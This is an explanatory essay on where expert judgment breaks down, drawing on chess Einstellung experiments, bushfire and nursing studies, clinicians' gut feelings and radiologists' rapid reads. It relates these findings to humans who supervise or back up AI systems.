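Kahneman and Klein worried about different problems. Klein was thinking of people who always do the same task but sometimes do it in an unfamiliar situation, as the fire chiefs did at the pumping station. Kahneman was thinking of people who use what they know for a new purpose. For example, a financial analyst who is good at judging whether a company will sell its products may go on to judge whether its shares are cheap, which depends on what other investors already know. An organisation can catch Kahneman's problem by comparing the question it is asking with the questions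 the person has seen answered. Klein's problem is harder to catch because the question is the same as usual.

There can also be surprisingly little experience behind a job title. Krasuski (2015), in *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground*, reports that the most experienced fire commander in Warsaw had spent 1,256 hours in command, or about 157 eight-hour days over a whole career. If one hour in fifty involved chemical fires, the commander would have had about 25 hours with them. Krasuski wants computers to take over some of these decisions, so he has a reason to stress the limits of human skill, and the figure leaves out what officers learn from fires they attend without commanding. Still, it makes it plausible that a commander's skill might cover only a narrow range of fires, as he warns.

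Outsiders can judge performance more easily on some tasks than on others. *Psychological insights for judging expertise and implications for adversarial legal contexts* distinguishes "show-it" performances from "know-it" ones, which are less visible, measurable and immediate. A temperature forecast is close to the "show-it" end. An auditor's opinion that a company's accounts contain no fraud is close to the "know-it" end, and the auditor's demonstrated skill at auditing customers' debts is little evidence that this opinion is right.

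### Why confidence does not mark the edge

Kahneman's illusion of validity, the feeling that he knew how each officer candidate would do, suggests that experts often feel no less sure of themselves when they leave the area they know. He had probably learned something real about how the candidates behaved in field tests and interviews, but he mistook this for knowledge of how they would behave as officers. Kahneman and Klein explain the feeling by noting that confidence often depends much more on how well the evidence fits together than on how good it is. Flimsy, repetitive evidence therefore tends to make people too confident.

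A small calculation shows how far agreement and accuracy can come apart. Suppose a selector makes n observations of each candidate. Each observation correlates v with later performance, and any two of them correlate ρ with each other. If the selector scores all of them on the same scale, the correlation between their average and later performance is

v·√n / √(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

With five observations and v at 0.3, the average correlates 0.67 with performance if the observations are unrelated to each other. If they correlate 0.8 with each other, perhaps because all five mostly reflect how self-assured the candidate seems, the average correlates only 0.33 with performance, which is hardly better than a single observation. Yet the selector with the repetitive evidence is likely to feel surer than the one with mixed evidence, because all five observations agree.

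The same can happen when an expert meets an unfamiliar case. If its visible features form a pattern the expert knows, the judgment will come easily and feel right, even if those features no longer predict the outcome.

Some professionals seem to know where their competence ends. Kahneman and Klein say that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests for judgments outside their field. A structural engineer knows that some questions should go to a chemical engineer, or to a structural engineer who works with other materials. Kahneman and Klein associate this restraint with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Restraint is easier, though, when the request is obviously outside the expert's field. Psychologists have run several experiments in which the task still looks like the one the expert knows.

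### Changing part of a familiar task

In the best known of these experiments, published in 1973, Chase and Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master put back about 16 of some 25 pieces, and a beginner about four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Only one master took part, but the result has held up fairly well. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled later studies and found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns occur there by chance. Masters evidently have a good memory for the kinds of chess positions they have seen, and a more or less ordinary memory otherwise. Larrick and Feiler call this lack of transfer to other domains one of the main findings about expertise.

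Random boards are an extreme change because nothing on them makes sense as chess. Chess960 is a milder change, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game. This makes memorised openings useless but changes almost none of the other rules, and after a dozen or so moves the positions start to look like those of normal games. Wesley So and Hikaru Nakamura, who won the first two official Chess960 world championships in 2019 and 2022, were already among the world's best at ordinary chess. Most of the field were strong players of ordinary chess, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a good deal of a grandmaster's skill carries over.

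Changes to the rules themselves may do more damage. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play altered versions of bridge against a computer. Changes to the game's deeper structure hurt experts more than novices, while the reverse was true of changes to its look. According to *Expertise as mental set*, the change that troubled the experts was to the bidding procedure. The usual explanation is that experts had practised the old procedures until they became automatic, and so found them hard to suppress.

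According to *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), the bridge experts in this experiment still beat the novices at the altered game, so it doesn't show that experts do worse than novices when conditions change, though people often cite it as evidence of that. An expert whose score falls from 90 to 70 has lost more than a novice whose score falls from 50 to 45, but is still the better player. Someone deciding whom to put in charge needs to know who is better after the change, whereas the size of the fall matters mainly to someone who has been relying on the expert's old record.

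Experts sometimes do worse than novices. *Expertise as mental set* mentions a 1991 study by Marchant and colleagues in which expert accountants and novices read about a tax law that ruled out certain standard business deductions. The experts were less likely than the novices to apply the new rule correctly, even though they had just read it. Presumably the experts, unlike the novices, had to overcome a strong habit of allowing those deductions.

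Another result of this sort has held up less well. In 1995 Hecht and Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass. Bilalić and colleagues point out that in a more controlled replication two years later, people with experience of handling liquids did better. They also object that waiting tables doesn't make anyone an expert in the water-level task, and that changing a game's rules makes it a different game. If so, these studies show how people perform outside their field and leave open whether experts are inflexible within it.

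### The same fire under two descriptions

Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000), in *Knowledge partitioning*, tested experts within their own field by asking experienced bushfire fighters to predict how fires would spread. Spread depends mostly on wind and slope, because fires tend to run with the wind and uphill. The experts were usually accurate, but they made large errors when the two influences opposed each other, as when a light wind blows down a steep hill.

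In a second experiment, the researchers described physically identical fires either as fires that crews had to bring under control or as back-burns, which firefighters light themselves to use up the fuel in the path of a larger fire. The experts tended to expect a fire to follow the wind when they thought they were controlling it. When they thought it was a back-burn, they correctly expected it to climb the slope against the wind. The novices' predictions did not depend on the description.

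The description didn't affect the physics, but it was relevant to the job. Firefighters probably fight dangerous wildfires mostly in strong winds, when wind determines where the fire spreads, and light back-burns in gentler conditions, when slope matters more. If so, each habit makes sense in the conditions where it was learned. Lewandowsky and Kirsner conclude that expertise may consist of separate pieces of knowledge, some of which contradict each other.

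The experts already knew what they needed to know about slopes, but whether they used that knowledge depended on how the researchers framed the problem. This makes it harder to say whether a case lies inside or outside someone's experience. A person who backs up an AI system may face the same difficulty if the system labels a case on screen before the person has looked at it. Better presentation might also help. Lewandowsky, Dunn and colleagues (1997), in *Expertise in the management of bushfires*, found that visual aids in training helped people form a more connected understanding of how fires behave, and they proposed a computer display to highlight the critical variables.

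### When a good answer hides a better one

An expert can also fail on a problem well within their field that they are able to solve. In what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set, a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps the person from finding a better one.

Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that practice with one method can keep people from finding a simpler one. He gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same long method, then two that also had a short solution. More than 80% kept using the long method. He then gave them a puzzle that only the short method would solve, and 64% failed. Among people who had not done the first five puzzles, only 5% failed.

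Five puzzles aren't enough to make someone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues looked for the effect in chess players, whose ratings make their skill easy to grade. The average rated player scores about 1500, with a standard deviation of 200. The 34 stronger players in the first experiment ranged from candidate masters, about three standard deviations above average, to grandmasters, more than five above.

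The researchers showed them a position and asked for the quickest way to win. The position allowed a five-move win by "smothered mate", a famous sequence that every serious player learns young, and a less familiar win in three. Anyone who missed the shorter win then saw the position again with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked but the shorter win did. The researchers showed only this second version to twenty-four weaker players, to measure how hard the shorter win was to find when the smothered mate wasn't available.

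| Players | Number | Found the shorter win with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | not needed |
| International masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (2 standard deviations above average) | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (1 above) | 8 | not tested | 13% |
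| Class C (average) | 8 | not tested | 0% |

For the stronger players, the percentages in the last column cover only those who missed the shorter win the first time. When the smothered mate was available, masters did about as well as Class B players did without it. The familiar solution lowered the masters' performance by the equivalent of roughly three standard deviations of skill, a gap at which the weaker player would normally have no chance in a game.

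Everyone noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. Those who failed to find one searched for a median of eight or nine seconds, about as long as those who succeeded. Bilalić and colleagues infer that the better players did not simply try harder. They probably had the shorter win stored more firmly in memory, so it came to mind within those few seconds.

That seems to explain why grandmasters did better, but it doesn't show that the others couldn't have found the shorter win by looking for longer. Candidate masters took two minutes on average to find the shorter win when the smothered mate was removed, but they stopped looking after about eight seconds when it was present because they already had an answer that worked. Stopping early may therefore explain some of their failures, and it would be easier to correct than a gap in knowledge.

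More time might not be enough, however. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, tracked the eyes of expert players and found that the first idea kept drawing their attention towards information consistent with it and away from the rest, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. When one player was told that the quick win had been there all along, he said "No, it is impossible" and insisted that it must have been a different problem, according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*. Doctors who fix on a first diagnosis may make much the same mistake.

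A second experiment used more ordinary positions and asked 36 other strong players for the best move. With a familiar alternative present, international masters and grandmasters found the best move on the four harder problems 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. These figures were again close to those of players about three standard deviations weaker who saw versions without the familiar alternative. On a fifth, easier problem, all the strong players found the best move. So the effect depends on the difficulty of the better solution as well as the player's skill. It also seems to depend on the familiar move being a good one, since expert players avoided it when researchers made it an outright blunder.

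The third experiment is perhaps the closest to supervising an AI system, because it concerned a learned exception. Twelve specialists in a particular opening saw a position where the standard plan works, then one where a bishop on a different square makes the same plan bad. They solved both. In the third position the bishop was still on the bad square, but a knight had also moved, and the plan was good again. Four of the five grandmasters worked this out, but the other grandmaster and all seven weaker specialists did not. Most players considered the right plan and rejected it because they recognised the problem with the bishop but didn't see that the knight's new position had solved it. Similarly, a supervisor who has learned when an AI system's advice is wrong could override it in a case where some further factor makes the advice right.

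Bilalić and colleagues also showed both solutions of the first problem to twelve other strong players and asked how many players at each level would find the better one. They guessed 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters, and one said "No Master would miss" it. The true figures were 18% and 0%. This bears on how organisations choose people. Peers have useful knowledge of what an expert is capable of, but once they have seen the answer, they seem to be poor judges of what the expert will actually find.

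### A predictable world with new rules

The players in these experiments could all have found the right answer using what they knew. In other unfamiliar cases, the relation between the cues and the outcome has changed, so careful use of the old knowledge leads to the wrong answer. The lens equation shows how much this can reduce accuracy.

We can change only G in the earlier example with strong, regular cues. G is the match between the weights a person gives the cues and the weights the cues should have. C, which stands for anything useful the person picks up beyond the formulas, stays at 0.

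| | Familiar cases | Changed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, Re | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Consistency, Rs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Matching, G | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Achievement, r | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Achievement if Rs were 1 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

Achievement falls from 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.77 to 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.16. The world is as predictable as before, and someone who knew the new weights could do as well as ever. The person is just as consistent, so a manager who checked whether they treated similar cases alike would find nothing wrong. Being more careful would hardly help, since even perfect consistency would raise achievement only to 0.18.

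A fall in G from 0.95 to 0.20 may sound contrived, but it doesn't take much to produce one. Suppose a nurse judges how likely patients are to have an infection from two cues, temperature and drowsiness, which are unrelated to each other and measured on the same scale. G is then the sum of the products of the two sets of weights, divided by the length of each set:

G = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (√(a₁² + a₂²) · √(b₁² + b₂²))

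Here a₁ and a₂ are the weights the nurse gives temperature and drowsiness, and b₁ and b₂ are the correct weights. Suppose only temperature matters in adults, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. The nurse uses 3 and 1, which slightly overweights drowsiness, and G is 3/√10, or 0.95. The nurse then moves to a ward for newborns. Infected newborns are often cold instead of feverish, and in this invented ward the correct weights are −1 for temperature and 8 for drowsiness. If the nurse keeps using 3 and 1, G is (−3 + 8)/(√10 × √65), or 0.20.

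A program that has learned the adult weights perfectly has a G of 1 among adults, better than the nurse's, but −0.12 among newborns, which is slightly worse than useless. The nurse does better among newborns only because a small error about adults happened to move the nurse's weights closer to the correct ones for newborns. A second nurse who made the opposite error, with weights of 3 and −1, would also have a G of 0.95 among adults, but −0.43 among newborns.

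The equation applies equally to people and machines. Any judge who learned the weights from the old cases and has nothing else to go on will apply them to the new ones, and how well this works is mostly luck. The skill that the formulas miss offers little protection here. If C were 0.17, the average for experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, achievement after the change would rise only from 0.16 to 0.19.

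Kahneman and Klein mention a real case that may have worked like this, in which firefighters were in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports had been unexpectedly damaged. Firefighters learn how long a building can burn before it is likely to fall. Damaged shielding shortens that time, so burning time still predicts collapse, but not in the way their experience has taught them. If they can't see the damage, the fire looks like one they can still fight.

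The person has a real advantage over the machine if they have also worked with newborns, or if they understand why infection raises an adult's temperature and can work out that a newborn's body may not respond the same way. The equation leaves out this kind of understanding because it represents a judge as a fixed set of weights. Researchers disagree about whether experts tend to have it or lose it through long practice.

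### Whether expertise itself becomes a liability

In 2010, the management scholar Erik Dane gave one side of the dispute the name "cognitive entrenchment." He argued that as people gain expertise, their ideas about how their field works become more stable, which makes it harder for them to adapt or think of something radically new. He did not consider this inevitable, and expected people to become less entrenched if they worked in changing conditions or paid attention to things outside their field.

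*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) makes the stronger claim that experts "reliably underperform novices" when a problem resembles their usual ones but has different causes. According to this theory, the resemblance triggers the expert's pattern recognition, which produces an answer that feels as good as any other. Nothing prompts the expert to check it, and thinking harder doesn't help because the expert is still using the same unsuitable concepts. A novice has no strong first impression, so they proceed cautiously. Mars expects the error to be worst when the two fields share a vocabulary, when people want an answer immediately and when feedback is slow.

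The main example is the financial crisis of 2008. Banks had hired physicists and mathematicians, who priced complicated investments with methods that work for physical systems. But traders, unlike particles, change their behaviour because of the models. When many traders follow similar models and sell at once, they can cause the crash that was improbable according to those models.

This is a persuasive account of how clever people go wrong together, but it doesn't show that novices would have done better. Mars correctly notes that people without physics training would not have built the models, but they might have priced the investments even worse by other means. The paper reports no new experiments, but it makes a testable prediction that when two fields look alike but work differently, experts in one should do worse in the other than complete beginners. For a fair test, researchers would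 have to decide which pairs of fields qualify before seeing who fails.

The evidence supports the weaker claim better than the stronger one. The tax accountants did fall below novices. The bushfire experts changed their predictions when the description changed and the novices did not, but this doesn't mean that the novices were right more often. The bridge experts lost more than the novices but stayed ahead of them. In chess, the strongest players were hurt least. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the position with both solutions to several players weaker than candidate masters, and all of them missed the shorter win. If expertise itself were the problem, the grandmasters should have been the most stuck on the smothered mate, since they had known it the longest.

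The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies changed different things. In the chess problems, the better answer was still good chess, so knowing more chess made players more likely to find it. The new tax law contradicted what accountants had learned, so a stronger habit could only get in the way. More expertise should therefore help with a rare case that follows the usual rules, but it may hurt when the rules have changed without any visible sign. An organisation would need to consider which kind of case it expects before concluding that its most senior person is the safest choice.

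Mars extends the theory to AI systems that send each input to one of several specialised parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, for instance, a router selects which parts of the network will process each piece of text. The router has to select something, so if no part is suitable, it will select the least unsuitable one, which will still produce a fluent answer. Mars offers these cases as theoretical illustrations, but language models do make Einstellung-like errors, giving the well-known answer to a puzzle that someone has altered.

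Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki suggested in 1986 why some experts might avoid treating a new case as the nearest familiar one. They distinguished routine experts, who solve familiar problems quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who also understand why their methods work and can change them or invent new ones. Hatano had studied masters of the abacus, who calculate very quickly by picturing the beads. The best of them could remember about fifteen digits after hearing them once, but their memory for letters or the names of fruit was ordinary. This narrow skill is no defect in people who add numbers all day, and broader training would probably have slowed them down.

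Hatano and Inagaki thought people were more likely to become adaptive if their work varied, if they could experiment safely, and if those around them valued understanding as well as results. These conditions resemble Dane's suggestions for avoiding entrenchment. They are missing from many jobs monitoring automated systems, where cases look alike and experimenting may be forbidden.

The chess experiments can't show whether the grandmasters were adaptive in this sense or had simply stored more patterns. Bilalić and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and argue that flexibility in chess comes from knowledge. The distinction matters more when the rules change. A nurse who has only stored patterns from adults would need to see several sick newborns before judging them well, while one who understands how the body regulates its temperature might suspect a problem in the first one she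 sees. Both could have the same record on the adult ward, so an employer couldn't use it to decide which of them to move to newborn care.

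## Estimating whether experts notice that something is wrong

A nurse who has only worked with adults may misjudge the first sick newborn she sees. But she may still notice that something about the infant is odd and ask a colleague to look, which could protect the infant as well as a correct diagnosis would. Researchers call this anomaly detection, which means noticing that a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern before knowing what it is. The fire chiefs at the ruptured oil tank did this when they realised they didn't recognise the fire and sent for people who might. An organisation that uses people to back up AI often needs only this from them, because others can help find the answer once someone has raised the alarm.

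### Broken patterns outside, faulty intuitions inside

Kahneman and Klein consider the ability to notice anomalies a mark of real expertise. They mention doctors who realise that an illness fits no familiar category and begin deliberately searching for the diagnosis. They distinguish noticing something odd in the world from noticing a fault in one's own judgment, so this is consistent with their view that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

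An anomaly breaks a pattern in the outside world, so a doctor can notice it by comparing the patient with hundreds of earlier ones. To catch a faulty intuition, the doctor would have to know where it came from, which people can't observe. A puzzle that the psychologist Shane Frederick studied shows the difficulty. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, and this wrong answer feels no different from a right one. The ball costs 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, but about half of the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at some less selective ones.

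Experts, however skilled, can therefore notice that a case is unfamiliar only if something about the case itself looks unusual. They also need to know what ordinary cases look like. Skill often covers only part of a job, so a person may quickly spot oddities in one task but miss them in another.

People can partly make up for the lack of an inner warning by deciding in advance what would count as trouble. Surgeons who remove gallbladders through small incisions told Klein's research group that they give themselves a time limit. If they still can't identify the duct they are looking for after another five minutes, they switch to open surgery. They can follow this rule even if they can't tell that they have misjudged the anatomy.

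### How people come to doubt their picture of events

Gary Klein uses what he calls the data/frame theory to explain how people notice trouble. People make sense of events by starting from an existing idea of what is going on, such as a story or a mental map, which *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* calls a frame. The frame determines which of the things a person could attend to count as data, and the data can in turn change the frame. According to Klein's website, he introduced the theory in 2006 with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman, but he and other colleagues had already been applying the idea to detecting problems early.

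Klein, Pliske and colleagues (1999) selected 52 incidents from earlier interviews with experts and also interviewed some surgeons and wildland firefighters. They developed their account over the next six years, drawing on a collection of more than 1,000 incidents. They were responding to David Cowan's earlier model, in which a person notices small discrepancies between what is happening and what they want to happen, and recognises a problem once these have built up enough. Klein's group objected that the model assumes the hardest step, because a novice may not see any discrepancy.

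In one of their cases, an experienced neonatal nurse was supervising a trainee near the end of a shift when she walked past an incubator and noticed that the baby's colour was off and the skin mottled. The chart showed an unstable temperature, and a small cut on the heel, made several minutes earlier for a blood test, was still bleeding. The trainee said the baby seemed sleepy. The experienced nurse immediately fetched a doctor, who started antibiotics. The trainee had seen the temperature fall over four readings and had turned up the heat in the incubator each time she noticed it, because in her frame this was a healthy baby who was cold. The experienced nurse took the same readings, together with the other signs, to mean an infection.

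In Klein's account, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. Something goes wrong, such as an infection. Nobody perceives this directly.
2. It produces symptoms, which reach the person through their own senses or an instrument. Either may be too slow, too crude or too unreliable to reveal them.
3. The person sees a symptom as odd, if their frame and experience give them some expectation that it violates.
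4. They then question the frame, or else explain the symptom away and keep it.
5. If they question it, they look for more data and may adopt a different frame, in which earlier details take on a new meaning.

For subtle cues, Klein's group think the third and fifth steps may be a single act. When the experienced nurse saw that the baby's skin colour was wrong, she already saw a baby who might be ill, without first working out what the colour meant. She could do this because she had the idea of an infected baby ready.

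The oddity can also be something that fails to happen. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of a US Navy ship received a report that Iraq had fired a missile in his direction. He prepared his crew, but noticed that no other ship was sending messages about the missile, which any ship nearby should have detected. He concluded that the report was probably wrong, and it was. A less experienced officer might not have known to expect those messages.

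The researchers thought a person's attitude mattered too. In about half of the neonatal cases, the nurses were already watching for babies who were getting worse. Skilled weather forecasters start a shift by looking for the "problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather they will need to watch, while weaker forecasters just try to make the best prediction.

This account relies on remembered incidents, as the fireground study does. Nobody collected cases in which an equally experienced nurse walked past the incubator and noticed nothing. To learn how often experts notice that something is wrong, researchers have to record their hunches before anyone knows the outcome.

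### What a hunch is worth

The value of a hunch depends on how common the trouble is. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 children who see a family doctor with an acute illness have a serious infection, which is about the real figure. Suppose also that the doctor is 25 times as likely to have a hunch that something is wrong when a child has such an infection as when the child doesn't. Statisticians call this figure of 25 the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

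odds after the hunch = odds before the hunch × likelihood ratio

Before the hunch, the odds of a serious infection are 5 to 995, or about 0.005. Multiplying by 25 gives 0.126, and converting back to a probability gives 0.126/1.126, or about 11%. A hunch therefore raises the chance of a serious infection from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 9, which means about eight out of nine hunches are still false alarms.

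The likelihood ratio doesn't measure how many seriously ill children a doctor misses. A doctor who has a hunch that something is wrong with 50% of seriously ill children and 2% of the others has a ratio of 25, and so does a doctor who has that hunch about 20% and 0.8%. In 10,000 children, of whom 50 are seriously ill, the first doctor misses 25 and the second misses 40.

Two doctors can differ like this because one is better at telling sick children from healthy ones, or because one needs a stronger impression before raising the alarm. Signal detection theory separates these. It treats each impression as a number that varies from child to child, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and averages higher for sick children than for healthy ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages. The decision threshold is the number above which the doctor raises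 the alarm. (Medical papers often use "sensitivity" for the share of sick patients who are caught, which depends on both.)

Suppose a doctor with a d′ of 2 sees 10,000 children, 50 of them seriously ill. The threshold is measured from the average impression a healthy child makes.

| Decision threshold | Sick children caught | Healthy children flagged | Chance that a flagged child is sick | Sick children missed |
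|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 1,579 | 3% | 8 |
| 2 | 25 | 226 | 10% | 25 |
| 3 | 8 | 13 | 37% | 42 |

The doctor is equally perceptive in all three rows. The highest threshold gives the largest share of correct hunches, more than a third, but the doctor sends most of the sick children home. A manager who judged people by how often their alarms were correct would therefore tend to reward those who raise too few.

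If p is the chance of a serious infection before the hunch, it is worth acting on a hunch when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)

With p at 0.005, (1 − p)/p is 199. A hunch with a likelihood ratio of 25 is therefore worth acting on if missing a sick child is at least about eight times as bad as taking a second look at a healthy one, and few people would doubt that it is.

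### Doctors' gut feelings about children

These invented figures are close to those of a real study. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), analysed records of 3,890 children who saw family doctors or community paediatricians in Flanders. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether the clinical evidence suggested serious illness and, separately, whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they did not know why. A panel that did not know these answers later decided which children had been admitted to hospital with a serious infection.

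Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, asked a similar question about 8,377 children in England with a cough and respiratory infection. The outcome was admission to hospital with such an infection within 30 days. The table's likelihood ratio for the English children is calculated from the paper's published counts.

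| | Flanders, all children | Flanders, children judged not seriously ill | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 3,890 | 3,369 | 8,377 |
| Serious infections or admissions | 21 | 6 | 78 |
| Chance before a hunch | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Hunches | 120 | 46 | 1,706 |
| Hunches that proved right | 13 | 2 | 30 |
| Likelihood ratio | 22.4 | 25.5 | 1.9 |
| Chance after a hunch | 10.8% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
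| Cases with no hunch | 8 of 21 | 4 of 6 | 48 of 78 |

The ratio of about 25 comes from the children whom doctors had examined and judged not seriously ill. For those children the starting chance was under 2 in 1,000, so a hunch raised it to about 4%, not 11%. This group matters most for anomaly detection because the hunch went against the evidence. Hunches caught two children whom the clinical assessment would have missed, but they also produced 44 false alarms. Four other children were missed by both the assessment and the hunch.

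Two out of six is very little evidence. Van den Bruel and colleagues put the likelihood ratio between 7.9 and 82, which would make the chance of serious infection after a hunch 1% to 13%. The other eleven correct hunches concerned children whom the doctor had already judged seriously ill or for whom that judgment was missing, so gut feeling may have added nothing in most of the cases where it was right. Doctors also referred more of the children they had a hunch about, and the extra hospital tests could have found infections that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

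In the study, after allowing for other signs, the odds that a doctor had a hunch were about 36 times as high if the parents thought this illness was different from any the child had had before. Hunches were also more likely if the child was drowsy, was breathing differently or didn't laugh, but fever did not make them more likely. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite other research suggesting that gut feeling depends mainly on knowing what is normal, and much less on knowing the dangerous illness. If so, the parents were useful because they knew what was normal for their own child. Experienced doctors had fewer hunches of this kind, and theirs were no more accurate, perhaps because they had learned to treat the same signs as ordinary evidence.

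Doctors did not always refer a child when they felt that something was wrong. Nine of the 21 seriously ill children were not referred at the first visit, and doctors had felt that way about four of them. One of the four was a drowsy, inconsolable one-year-old with pneumonia, whose doctor suspected an asthma attack.

The English results are much less encouraging. Doctors and nurses reported a gut feeling for one child in five, compared with about one in 32 in Flanders, and they were far more likely to prescribe antibiotics when they had one. Children who prompted a gut feeling were more than twice as likely to be admitted to hospital, but the difference almost disappeared once Turnbull and colleagues adjusted for recorded signs such as wheezing. The gut feelings therefore seem to have contained little of the extra knowledge that C measures in the lens equation.

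The two studies probably measured different things. On the English form, clinicians recorded only whether their gut feeling was that something was wrong, and many seem to have said yes whenever a child was plainly ill. When Turnbull and colleagues looked only at hunches about children who had seemed mildly ill, they still found no link with admission. But there were just 242 such children, and at the average rate only two or three of them would have been admitted. An emergency department study, *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, also found that a sense of alarm did not significantly predict serious bacterial infection, although a sense of reassurance helped to rule it out. The Flemish result may be real, but it applies only to hunches that contradict an otherwise reassuring examination, and nobody seems to have confirmed it in a large enough sample.

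### Half a second with a mammogram

Researchers can test radiologists with much less ambiguity, because they already know which images come from women with cancer. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes a 2013 study in which Karla Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. Some contained the kind of subtle abnormality that radiologists often miss even with unlimited time. The radiologists' d′, a measure of how well they could tell abnormal mammograms from normal ones, was about 0.7 at the shortest exposure and about 1 at the longest, where 0 is chance. Novices could not do the task at all. After a half-second exposure, though, the radiologists could locate the abnormality no better than chance.

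This looks like a very pure form of anomaly detection, since the radiologists sensed that an image was abnormal without finding anything in it. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested how far this ability extends. They showed 23 breast specialists 200 single-breast mammograms for half a second each. The specialists rated each image from 0 (confidently normal) to 100 (confidently abnormal).

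The results are given as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Rating everything too high or too low doesn't change a radiologist's AUC, so AUC measures sensitivity independently of the threshold.

| Images compared with those of healthy women | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| Breast with cancer | 0.81 |
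| Earlier image with signs of cancer that radiologists had missed | 0.65 |
| Healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one | 0.64 |
| Earlier image with no visible sign, from a woman who later developed cancer | 0.56 |

The images in the last row contained nothing for a radiologist to find, yet 20 of the 23 specialists did better than chance. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* mentions the hypothesis that they respond to a change in texture across the whole breast. But 0.56 is a very weak signal. It means that, given one image from a woman who would later develop cancer and one from a woman who would not, a specialist would rate the first higher 56 times out of 100.

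Later work supports the finding but suggests it is less useful for individual decisions. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* replicated it and found that untrained people performed at chance even with unlimited time, so the ability depends on expertise. *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* had 39 radiologists rate the same images twice. Only 13 reached the minimum standard of agreement with their own earlier ratings, and agreement between radiologists was poor. The average of many specialists' first impressions may contain real information, but one specialist's first impression of a single image is a weak warning.

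### Turning nurses' worry into a warning

Hospitals have found a way to pool weak impressions without asking anyone to state them. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reports that nurses often recognise by intuition, rather than from routine measurements, that a patient is getting worse. When they are worried, they check the patient more often and write more notes. The CONCERN Early Warning System, a machine-learning program developed by researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere, looks for this behaviour in hospital records. Every hour it gives each patient a green, yellow or red mark that the patient's nurses and doctors can see.

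The system can therefore use signs of a nurse's concern, such as an extra check on a patient during the night, even when the nurse feels too unsure to call a doctor. It also passes this information to people who weren't in the room.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025) reports a year-long trial that randomly assigned 74 units in four US hospitals either to display the marks or to carry on as usual. Patients died in 181 of 33,024 hospital stays with the system and 265 of 27,869 without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the system. Patients in those units also had slightly less sepsis and shorter stays. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, perhaps because teams acted earlier on patients who were getting worse.

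This is the strongest evidence that nurses' worry contains useful information, because the trial was large and measured deaths. The size of the effect is less certain, because the survival analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event. It counted a death only if no other serious event had come first. Units with the system had more unplanned transfers, and their death count may have left out some patients who died after those transfers.

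The trial tested what happens when a program collects signs of concern from many entries and shows the result to a whole team, so it also doesn't show that a nurse reliably notices when a patient is in danger. Rossetti told Columbia University Irving Medical Center that the program would not work without the nurses' decisions and expertise. A hospital that cut back on bedside nurses because the program was monitoring patients would remove the program's source of information.

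### What people miss while looking for something else

The nurses and radiologists in these studies were looking for signs of illness in general. People are much worse at noticing a problem when they are searching for something else. Inattentional blindness is psychologists' term for failing to notice something plainly visible because attention is elsewhere.

In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small round growths that can be cancerous. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of the 25 untrained people who did the same task noticed the gorilla, so expertise may have helped, but not much.

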